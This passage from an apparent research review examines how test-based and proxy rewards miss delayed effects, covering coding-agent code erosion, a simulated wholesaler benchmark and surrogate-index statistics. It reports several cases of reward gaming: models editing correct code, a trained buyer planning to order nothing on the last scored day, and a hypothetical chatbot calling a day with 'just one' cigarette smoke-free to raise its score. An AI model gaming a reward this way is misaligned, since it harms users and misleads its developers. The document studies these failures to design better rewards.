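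In one problem the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measure quality in two ways, both separate from the tests. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with every branch. Each function f gets a mass based on its complexity and its number of lines of code (SLOC):

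$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)},\qquad \text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

For example, a function with complexity 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each, they add 120, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

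The table shows results for five of the 15 models. A checkpoint counts as fully passed only if the program also passes the tests from all earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all new tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
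| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

No model got through every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed the core tests about equally often, but Opus 4.7 concentrated far more of its code's complexity in large functions. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5 per cent. In one eight-checkpoint problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

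For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub. The repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent, since a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature and a commit to a mature project may change very little.

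The benchmark gives little evidence that high erosion harms the agents' later work, even though it looks bad to a programmer. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Eroded code may hurt human programmers more than it hurts agents, but the study didn't test this.

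The benchmark also doesn't show that test rewards cause the problem, because it measures finished products from several companies, which trained them on different data with different rewards. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid huge functions, needless checks and similar faults, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could evidently write less eroded code but didn't do so by default. The share of checkpoints it passed completely also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, and in most cases prompting lowered the starting level of erosion without stopping its growth.

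### Whether passing code hinders the next change

Later checkpoints may be harder, so a falling pass rate doesn't prove that the earlier code caused the drop. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations by running the same task from two starting points. The study uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent starts once from the developers' code at that point and once from the code it produced itself.

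Across five coding systems and two underlying models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when success also required passing all the tests from earlier changes. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's own code failed some of those tests before the new task began.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. In 619 such cases, excluding tasks that the earlier code had already solved, agents scored 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code than from the developers' code (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This is the best available evidence against the idea that agents' code passes its tests but causes problems in later tasks. Most of the disadvantage came from faults that a fuller set of tests would have caught at once, so a developer training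 an agent could account for them in the reward without waiting for later events.

The result covers only one or two further changes, and the five copies of the discount logic might cause no trouble until the tenth. Most of the changes were also small. Half of the developers' own versions altered 17 lines or fewer outside the tests, in projects with a median size of 1,744 lines. Another agent did the later work, so the study didn't measure how much time a person would have needed.

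Software maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined contributions that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

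A maintainer's refusal is a prediction based on long experience with similar code, not a measurement of what happened. METR also notes that the agents weren't given a chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so it doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Like the other two studies, METR's study tested trained agents without varying the reward.

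### Changing the reward for code

To find out how a test reward affects a model, researchers have to train the model on tests alone and compare it with the same model before training or trained with another reward. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) did this for debugging in *PreciseCoder*. They trained models to repair programs with a single faulty line, using a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and then checked how much of each edit was necessary. They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, where the right response is to change nothing.

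A second version of training added a reward for precise edits. Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and recall is the share of faults repaired. The two combine into a score called F₁, which for a passing repair equals 2 × precision/(1 + precision). A repair that changes four lines where one would do has a precision of 0.25 and an F₁ of 0.4. The test result had a weight of two-thirds in training and F₁ a weight of one-third. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B:

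| Training | Passed tests | Lines edited | Precision | Left correct code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 35.8% | 30.6% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| Tests and precise edits | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% |

Training on tests alone made the model more successful but also more likely to change code that already worked. Two larger models showed the same drop in precision and in the share of correct programs left unchanged. One likely reason is that every program in the training set contained a bug, so leaving the code unchanged never earned a reward. The precise-edit reward reversed this tendency even though its training set also contained no correct programs.

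The evidence that test rewards make edits longer is weaker. Zhan and colleagues report that the average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during the training run. But on new problems, the trained model changed slightly fewer lines than the untrained one, as the table shows. The researchers call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing, but these figures don't establish that, because the untrained model already edited far too much. A safer claim is that test-only rewards gave the model no incentive to stop over-editing. Shorter edits save reviewers' time, but the study didn't measure whether the repaired programs were easier to maintain.

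The precise-edit reward also needs a known correct repair to compare with, which most real tasks lack. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a grader instead. In the training method it builds on, an agent makes 16 attempts at a task. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and each of the four has an advantage of 0.75, even if its code is clumsy.

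The grader inspects the passing attempts in the code repository, can run its own checks, and ranks the attempts on qualities such as minimal changes, side effects and consistency with the rest of the code. Each attempt then gets a factor f between 0 and 1, and its new advantage is the old one times f divided by the average f. For example, with factors of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, four advantages of 0.75 become about 0.94, 0.94, 0.75 and 0.38. They still add up to 3, so the passing attempts as a group keep the same weight relative to the failing ones. When Dong and colleagues lowered the advantages without restoring this total, training became unstable.

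Xiaomi, which developed the method, got higher pass rates late in training and shorter working sessions with it than with test rewards alone. Like a maintainer's review, the grader's ranking is a prediction about code that nobody has yet had to extend, and a policy could learn to write code that the grader ranks highly but that is no easier to change.

Rewards for quality alone are easy to exploit. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combined unit tests with automatic checks for security and maintainability. When the reward used only the quality checks, the model wrote safer code that worked less often. A systematic review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), explains that such a model can score well on quality by writing empty programs or comments. It also notes that the project checked maintainability with a tool that looks for data-type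 errors, which covers only a small part of what makes code easy to maintain. The review found no well-documented study that trained a model on a learned maintainability reward and then measured maintainability with independent instruments. A decisive experiment would also need other programmers to change the resulting code over several rounds.

### A simulated wholesale business

In business, researchers can simulate the later effects and add them up in dollars. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which simulates a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. All three authors work at Oro AI, which built the benchmark, so they have an interest in its success.

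The agent is the wholesaler's buyer. Each morning it starts a new conversation with only its own notes from earlier days, looks up sales and stock in a database, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. The business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with fixed prices. The agent can also protect these six customers with a standing instruction to buy any missing goods at a local market, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

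Taking a loss to protect future orders tends to look like a mistake on the day. Suppose a supplier has promised a restaurant a box of tomatoes for $15, but would have to buy it at the local market for $25. Buying the box loses the supplier $10, while failing to deliver it costs only 75 cents in compensation. But if the restaurant responds by ordering four fewer boxes over the next month, at a profit of $5 each, the missed delivery costs the supplier $20.75 in total. In the benchmark's harsher conditions, a supplier loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10 per cent short. Empty shelves also lead the buyer to underestimate demand, because the database doesn't record shoppers who found nothing to buy.

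The benchmark has six businesses, each in three versions: a normal quarter, one in which customers react to shortfalls, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable after three weeks. Bansal and colleagues tested 16 frontier models and compared them with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past 14 days. The rule earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. Only three models earned more: GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon with $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 with $7,275. A scripted buyer that follows wholesalers' practices, including protection for all customers from the first day, earned $10,795.

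### Scores for single orders

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a buyer on one small skill, ordering onions while allowing for days when onions had sold out. The reward for each order was its estimated margin compared with the fixed rule. Training raised this reward on the business used for training, but that business's value over the full 90 days fell, and the gains didn't carry over to other businesses. Bansal and colleagues describe this result only briefly and don't say how large the fall was.

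They do explain it. The margin on onions left out three ways in which one order affects the rest of the business:

- Products share a truck, and suppliers charge a fee for orders below a minimum weight. Moving the onions to a supplier that is $5 cheaper can leave the first truck too light and cost $30.
- Today's onions are still in the warehouse tomorrow. A large order can take up space, force a price cut or spoil, and the loss falls on a later morning.
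- All purchases use the same cash. Money spent on onions may be missing when the business needs to buy tomatoes for a restaurant at the local market.

The single-order scores rewarded aggressive buying. In early prototypes, the warehouse had to refuse as many as 306 cases of goods in a quarter because it had no room. In the terms used earlier, bigger onion orders raised R but lowered D by more. This is a worse failure than the one with the discount codes, where tidy and untidy code earned the same reward. Delay explains only part of this failure. The truck fee is charged on the same order, but a score limited to onions would leave it out even if the score were calculated a year later.

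### Continuing from saved mornings to the end of the quarter

The next version of training scored the whole business at the end of the quarter. Playing all 90 days for every attempt would be slow, so Bansal and colleagues used saved runs by frontier models on four of the businesses. They picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the simulator repeat every earlier decision, which restored the same stock, cash, customers and notes. From there the model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, played four continuations to the end. All four had the same future demand and supplier problems as the saved run, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions.

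A continuation received a reward of 1 if it finished properly with a higher profit than the saved run, and 0 otherwise. Training then computed each continuation's advantage from its reward R_i and the average reward R̄ of the four:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R}$$

If one of the four wins, it gets an advantage of +3 and the three losers get −1 each. If two win, the winners get +1 each and the losers get −1 each. If all four win or all four lose, none of them affects training. This happened for half of the 16 saved mornings.

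Using dollars directly as the reward caused problems. The simulation counted a crashed run as a loss of $65,000. If one continuation crashes and three others lose $20,000 each, every survivor is $15,000 better than the average of the rest, and training reinforces all three even if the saved run did far better. With dollar rewards, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent over four updates, compared with 94 per cent for the win-or-lose version. The two versions also scaled the advantages differently, so the form of the reward may not account for the whole difference. The win-or-lose reward ignores the size of a win or loss. In one group, a continuation that missed the target by $94 got −1, the same reward it would have got for a much larger loss.

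Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a sixth business that had not been used in developing it. The trained and untrained versions each played 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Result on the new business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter the buyer switched protection off | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

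The clearest change is that the trained buyer stopped switching protection on and off. In its worst quarter, the untrained buyer misread a single order for onions, concluded that protection wasn't worth the money and switched it off 31 times in two days. Heavy losses fell from 25 to 8 per cent, a difference of two quarters that could easily be chance. Profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about $700 to a rise of about $3,700. Training brought no clear gain on another business used to choose between versions of the system.

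The test instructions already told both versions to protect every customer from the first morning, so training seems to have made the model follow a rule it had been given more consistently. There is no sign that the model learned the value of protection on its own. Training consisted of only four updates, each rewarding decisions from the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter.

Scoring the whole quarter also just moves the cut-off later. A buyer could raise the profit measured on day 90 by neglecting customers in the final week. To prevent this, the benchmark deducts an estimate of the orders that unhappy customers won't place in the following 28 days, and it writes off stock the business couldn't sell in time. Deliveries after the close still added nothing to the score, so the trained buyer noted a plan to order nothing on the last day, which would leave a real shop short of stock the next morning.

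### Recognising a delayed effect and acting on it

A system can neglect later effects because its reward omitted them or because it can't manage them, and the two problems need different remedies. The tests of frontier models on SMB Bench mostly concern the second problem. The instructions explained how the business would be valued after 90 days, and the final score counted lost customers. The task therefore gave the models reason to consider later orders, but most still did worse than a simple rule.

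Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them (21.4 per cent), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own missed deliveries. It both wrote this and protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7 per cent). Grok 4.7 named the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time. These figures leave out some good management, because a buyer that protected every customer from the start had nothing to correct. A model's notes are also an incomplete record of why it acts.

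The same gap between what models wrote and what they did appeared in ordinary stock decisions. In 136 cases a model wrote down a forecast of demand, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60 per cent of the forecast. In 50 cases GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol noted after a shortage that it should order more, but it did so in only 8. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the orders that the notes called for, the value of the business rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

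Developers can use a similar test to find out which problem they have, by stating the later effect in the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. GPT 5.5 wrote much less eroded code when Orlanski and colleagues asked it to, which suggests that the problem was more its default habits than its ability. The buyers that diagnosed their losses and carried on as before had a different problem, and telling them about the losses again probably wouldn't help much. The test can't show where an inability came from. A model trained only on short tasks may be bad at following a 90-day plan because it never had to follow one to earn a reward.

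Training on the full quarter only partly solved this second problem. The trained Qwen buyer kept its customers supplied, but it spent an average of $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases in the new business, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Almost 90 per cent of that spending went on goods it could have bought earlier from a wholesaler with the money it had at the time. An instruction to keep stocks low probably contributed. The reward included the cost of emergency purchases throughout training, but the buyer did not learn to order early enough to avoid them.

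## Detecting later effects from early measurements

A simulation of a wholesaler's quarter finishes quickly, but a developer who changes a chatbot may wait a year to learn how the change affected users. Online platforms have the same problem when they change their feeds, notifications or prices. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The companies care about results months later, so they look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer researchers who use tumour size as a surrogate for mortality.

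A developer can use a surrogate to check whether a training reward leaves out something important. The developer can also use the surrogate as the reward, but this is much riskier.

### What a surrogate has to capture

Suppose a chatbot helps people stop smoking, and its developer gives a random half of new users an updated version. Let A be 1 for the updated version and 0 for the old one. The late outcome Y is the number of months a user goes without cigarettes in the following year. The early measurements S, taken in the first two weeks, include the user's ratings and logged smoke-free days. X stands for facts known beforehand, such as how many cigarettes the user smoked a day.

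In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, write it as

$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Among users with the same early measurements and the same background, knowing which version they used must not improve a prediction of Y. A single measurement rarely meets this condition, because a new version can affect people in several ways. The surrogate index therefore combines several early measurements into one prediction:

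$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}_H[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\,]$$

H stands for historical data, which must be old enough to include the late outcome. For a new user who smoked 20 cigarettes a day, gave four stars and logged ten smoke-free days, the index is the average number of months that similar past users went without smoking.

Athey and colleagues proved that the average effect of a change on the index equals its average effect on the late outcome, under three assumptions. First, nothing that affects the outcomes may also affect who gets the change, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's condition must hold, so the early measurements have to carry the whole effect of the change. This assumption is called surrogacy. Third, the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the historical data, which is called comparability. The proof is short:

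$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X,A=a]\;\big|\;A=a\,\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mu(S,X)\;\big|\;A=a\,\big]$$

The first step always holds. The second step uses surrogacy to drop A from the inner average and comparability to replace that average with the historical one. Because assignment was random, subtracting the result for a = 0 from the result for a = 1 gives the effect of the update.

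Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from the nine-year data. An index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out later variation unrelated to the early measurements. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that its narrow confidence intervals don't account for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

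### How the index can get the sign wrong

Suppose the updated chatbot is more reassuring and raises ratings by one point. In the historical data, each extra point goes with half a month more without cigarettes, because people who like the chatbot keep using it. But the update also tells users that an occasional cigarette does no harm, and this costs them 0.8 months in a way that doesn't show in their ratings. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 months. The true effect is

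$$0.5\times 1-0.8=-0.3$$

The developer would release an update that makes users smoke more. Adding users to the experiment would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be wrong. Hung and Chen point out that such a direct effect can't be identified when no data set contains both the change and the late outcome. The developer needs an early measurement that detects the harm, such as a question in the second week about occasional cigarettes.

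The index can also fail when the whole effect passes through the early measurements. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with a lot of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index built from past viewing will include some of the effect of free time in the estimated effect of viewing, and so will overestimate how much an extra hour of viewing increases retention.

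In an extreme case, the index can have the wrong sign. Suppose half of the subscribers are loyal and half are casual. A change makes loyal subscribers watch five more hours a week, but nearly all of them would have stayed anyway. Casual subscribers watch one hour less, and the share who stay falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Average viewing rises by two hours while average retention falls by 2.5 percentage points. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when an early measure improves but the late outcome gets worse, even though the two usually rise together.

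Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, explain that when a hidden factor affects both the early measurements S and the late outcome Y, regressing Y on S and A is not a valid test of whether S carries the whole effect. The test takes a zero coefficient on A as evidence that it does. Suppose a new streaming layout adds two hours of viewing a week for everyone. Among people who watch ten hours a week, those with the new layout would have watched only eight without it, so they tend to have less free time than those with the old layout and are more likely to cancel. The regression will therefore show a harmful direct effect that doesn't exist.

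Researchers can use past experiments to get around hidden factors. Bibaut and colleagues ask whether experiments that raised viewing also raised retention, rather than whether people who watch more stay longer. Random assignment gives both groups in each experiment about the same amount of free time. But chance can still create a false pattern, because a group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will have both higher viewing and higher retention. Sigerson and colleagues note that even sham experiments, in which nothing is changed, produce a strong relation of this kind. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

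Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, apply a similar idea at the delivery company DoorDash. They predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, using the past experiments with the most similar early effects. They report that both surrogacy and comparability fail in data from 196 DoorDash experiments. Their method needs only daily average effects from each experiment, but it requires a large collection of long experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have.

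A further difficulty is that the standard index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has stopped, such as a training course, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. A new chatbot version stays in use and keeps affecting people after the test ends. To allow for this, the researchers predicted effects period by period in two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with more than a million users. On average, their method had 59.8 per cent less bias than two simpler forecasts.

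### Measuring with an index and training on it

An index can be accurate enough to measure later effects and still fail as a reward. Suppose each genuine smoke-free day in the first two weeks adds 0.2 months without cigarettes later, while each day a user wrongly logs as smoke-free subtracts 0.05 months, because the user stops noticing relapses. If 4 per cent of past smoke-free logs were wrong, a logged day is worth 0.96 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.19 months on average.

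A developer who uses the index to test a better evening reminder will probably get about the right answer, since the reminder has little effect on how honestly people log their days. Training on the index, however, makes the system more likely to tell users that a day with "just one" cigarette counts as smoke-free, because such replies reliably increase the number of logged days. Each extra day raises the index by 0.19, even though it lowers the true outcome by 0.05.

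The historical relation was correct for the behaviour that produced it, but training changed what a logged day indicated about later outcomes. Comparability is therefore a stronger assumption in training than in measurement. The relation has to hold for every reply the policy might learn to give, including replies that rarely appeared in the historical data, rather than just for the few changes under test.

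Something similar happens without machine learning when a team works towards a target. A participant in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper described a platform where activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days. A team could raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, but this would do little for 60-day activity. Yang and colleagues give an example from newspapers. If only the most dedicated subscribers read a certain section, reading it predicts loyalty until a promotion brings in less dedicated readers.

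Yang and colleagues prove that under the three assumptions, the policy that maximises the index also maximises the true outcome. The result still holds if the index exaggerates or understates differences between actions, as long as it ranks each pair of available actions correctly for each type of person. The index fails even this weaker condition in the "just one cigarette" example, because it ranks that reply above an honest one that leads to better results.

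A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome and still rank the options wrongly. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives examples where the correlation is strong but a rule that maximises the surrogate makes the wrong choice for everyone. Maier and colleagues describe results in which the effect of stronger optimisation depends on whether extreme scores come mainly from extreme quality or from extreme errors. If very large errors are more common than very good outcomes, selecting ever higher scores eventually stops helping, and in the worst cases it lowers the true value.

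A developer can refit the index on users of the newly trained model, which would show that logged days had become a less reliable predictor of the late outcome, Y. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling the outputs that an optimised model favours for the same purpose. With a surrogate index, however, the label is Y itself, so if Y takes a year to observe, each correction also takes a year, while the policy could exploit the old index within a single training run.

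### How often early and late results disagree

Sigerson and colleagues held a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants didn't consider changes of sign between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. They also suspected that published accounts exaggerate how often signs reverse, because reversals make more interesting stories. Microsoft once looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

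The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. It compared an index built from the first 14 days of an outcome with the measured average over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion in about 95 per cent of cases. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 per cent had a significant benefit after 63 days and none had a significantly harmful result.

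These figures overstate how well the early index predicts later effects. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the late outcome was already known. About 79 per cent of versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so always answering "no clear effect" would have matched the late result equally often. The index found only 65 per cent of the versions with a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile for Netflix, because shorter tests allow up to four times as many experiments, and running about 53 per cent more would make up for the missed improvements.

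Reversals do occur, and Sigerson and colleagues say they are more common with three kinds of change. One is a change to the quality or relevance of content. Another is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. The third is pricing on services such as Airbnb, where guests book different numbers of days ahead and a short test can give a distorted picture. These are some of the cases they collected, including two where only the size of the effect changed:

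| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after 1 month | Lower activity after 2 years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the comparison group after 3 months |
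| Pandora, a music service, varied its advertising load | Effects measured at 2 months | Effects up to more than twice as large after a year |
| Pinterest added badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |

The first three rows follow the same pattern. Users respond immediately to clickbait and excess notifications, but their annoyance builds up slowly. Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse as an experiment. Users put more effort into refining their searches, which an engagement measure could wrongly count as interest, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

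Chatbot replies are more like this group than like a new button or badge, because training changes the content itself. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that many platform experts had found that higher-quality posts tend to attract less engagement. Flattery may likewise increase engagement while making replies worse, though none of the experiments in the table involved a chatbot.

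Effects on whether people keep using a service also take time to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, it reaches about 15 per cent of it after one week and about 88 per cent after three months. Random variation could therefore easily hide a small harm in a one-week test.

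The evidence that reversals are rare is weaker than the experts' agreement suggests. Platforms usually stop an experiment early if it goes badly, so they seldom learn how a bad start would have developed. They reserve long tests for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. The reversals are also poorly documented. The two-year Facebook result, for example, comes from a journalist's book, and the published summaries don't give the size of the decline.

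### A newspaper that targeted discounts with an index

Yang and colleagues tested an index as the objective for a policy, which is closer to training than comparing product versions is. They worked with *The Boston Globe* to learn which digital subscribers to offer a discount so that more would stay. In the first experiment, 806 of about 45,000 subscribers paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling were more likely to get the discount, but everyone had some chance.

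The index predicted long-run revenue from early data on what a subscriber paid in the first six months and how many articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. Yang and colleagues then used machine learning to decide who should get the discount, aiming to maximise the predicted revenue. After 18 months they knew the actual revenue and could compare this policy with one built on early revenue alone and one built on the actual 18-month revenue.

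The index policy did significantly better than offering no discounts, except when the index used only the first month of data. One month was probably too short because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price. Policies built on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on offering no discounts. A discount immediately costs $15.52 for every subscriber who would have stayed at full price, while the revenue from people it persuades to stay arrives later.

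The index policy earned $8 less per subscriber than the policy built on the actual outcome, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72 per cent of subscribers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the index policy performed about as well as the other and that they can rule out large losses. That conclusion is fair, but the interval includes a loss of $20 per subscriber, which would matter to a newspaper.

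The study shows that training on an index can work when the choice is simple. The policy could only decide who got one discount. It couldn't invent a new way to make people open more articles, so it was unlikely to change the relation between reading and loyalty. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added some randomness to the choices so that the *Globe* could keep learning if its readers changed. A language model that chooses among all possible replies has many more ways to find errors in an index.

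A limited budget would also have made the *Globe*'s problem harder. Suppose the newspaper could afford to discount only one of two equally large groups. The index predicts a gain of $30 per subscriber for the first group and $10 for the second, but the true gains are $1 and $20. Although the index has the right sign for both groups, the newspaper would use it to choose the first and earn $1 per discount. Choosing a group at random would earn $10.50 on average. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* shows that correct signs are not enough to prevent such losses when the budget is limited.

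### What platform results say about training rewards

Nearly all the late outcomes in these experiments are revenue, time spent or continued use. A business may want to maximise these, but they can move in the opposite direction to users' welfare. For example, people who quit smoking no longer need a stop-smoking chatbot, while those who relapse come back, so an index that perfectly predicted continued use would favour the version that helps fewer people quit. The lack of reversals at Netflix shows that early viewing predicts later viewing, but not whether people were glad they spent the time watching.

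Platforms have tried to measure welfare more directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom have an effect on users' satisfaction or well-being large enough for a typical experiment to detect. The true effect may be zero, or it may be small and the experiment may have too few survey answers to detect it. On a service with 100 million users, even a change that makes one user in a hundred relapse would affect a million people.

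The platform experiments also involve much less optimisation pressure than training does. Netflix tested an average of between five and six versions at a time, and engineers had designed each one for a reason. Training selects among far more alternatives, so early and late results could agree in 95 per cent of product tests and still disagree under training.

The platform results are therefore most useful to a developer comparing a few finished models. They give some reason to trust an early measure for routine changes, but little support for using it as a reward.

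### A procedure for checking a reward

A developer can combine these methods to check for omitted effects. Before anyone sees results, the developer lists the later variables that matter. For the stop-smoking chatbot, these might include months without cigarettes, money spent on nicotine products, and whether users told their doctor about side effects. Hindsight ratings and audits of real conversations can suggest others. For each variable, the developer notes when it becomes measurable and which early measurements could mediate an effect on it.

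The next step is to train models from the same starting network with different rewards and assign users to them at random, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the reward. One reward might be the usual rating, and the other might add a score for accurate advice about relapses. Each user should keep the same model throughout, because habits take time to form. Including models from early and late in training also helps, because the test then covers different levels of optimisation pressure.

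Two training runs with the same reward can also differ by chance. If such runs typically vary by 0.02 standard deviations in the late outcome, the difference between two single runs has a random error of about 0.028, however many users take part. With four runs per reward, the error falls to 0.014. For large models, these repeated runs may be the most expensive part of the procedure. A developer can reduce the cost by testing small models first, using unit tests for incentives or replay from saved states where the task allows it.

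The third step is a long-run holdout, a random group that keeps the old model after everyone else has moved to the new one. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that use such comparisons, run over 6 to 12 months, to set team goals. If the developer keeps updating the new model, the holdout measures the combined effect of all the updates. To test one reward, the developer then has to keep a second group on an unchanged version of the new model. The follow-up should also include people who have stopped using the chatbot, because leaving them out would hide the harm if the people who fared worst left first.

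The size of these groups depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the effect in standard deviations, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and 1 − β is the chance of detecting a real effect. With α = 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.80. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires 2 × 2.80²/0.02², or about 40,000 people per group. If half of users would otherwise stay off cigarettes for the whole year, an effect of this size changes that share by one percentage point.

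| Smallest effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 |
| 0.02 standard deviations | 40,000 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 157,000 |

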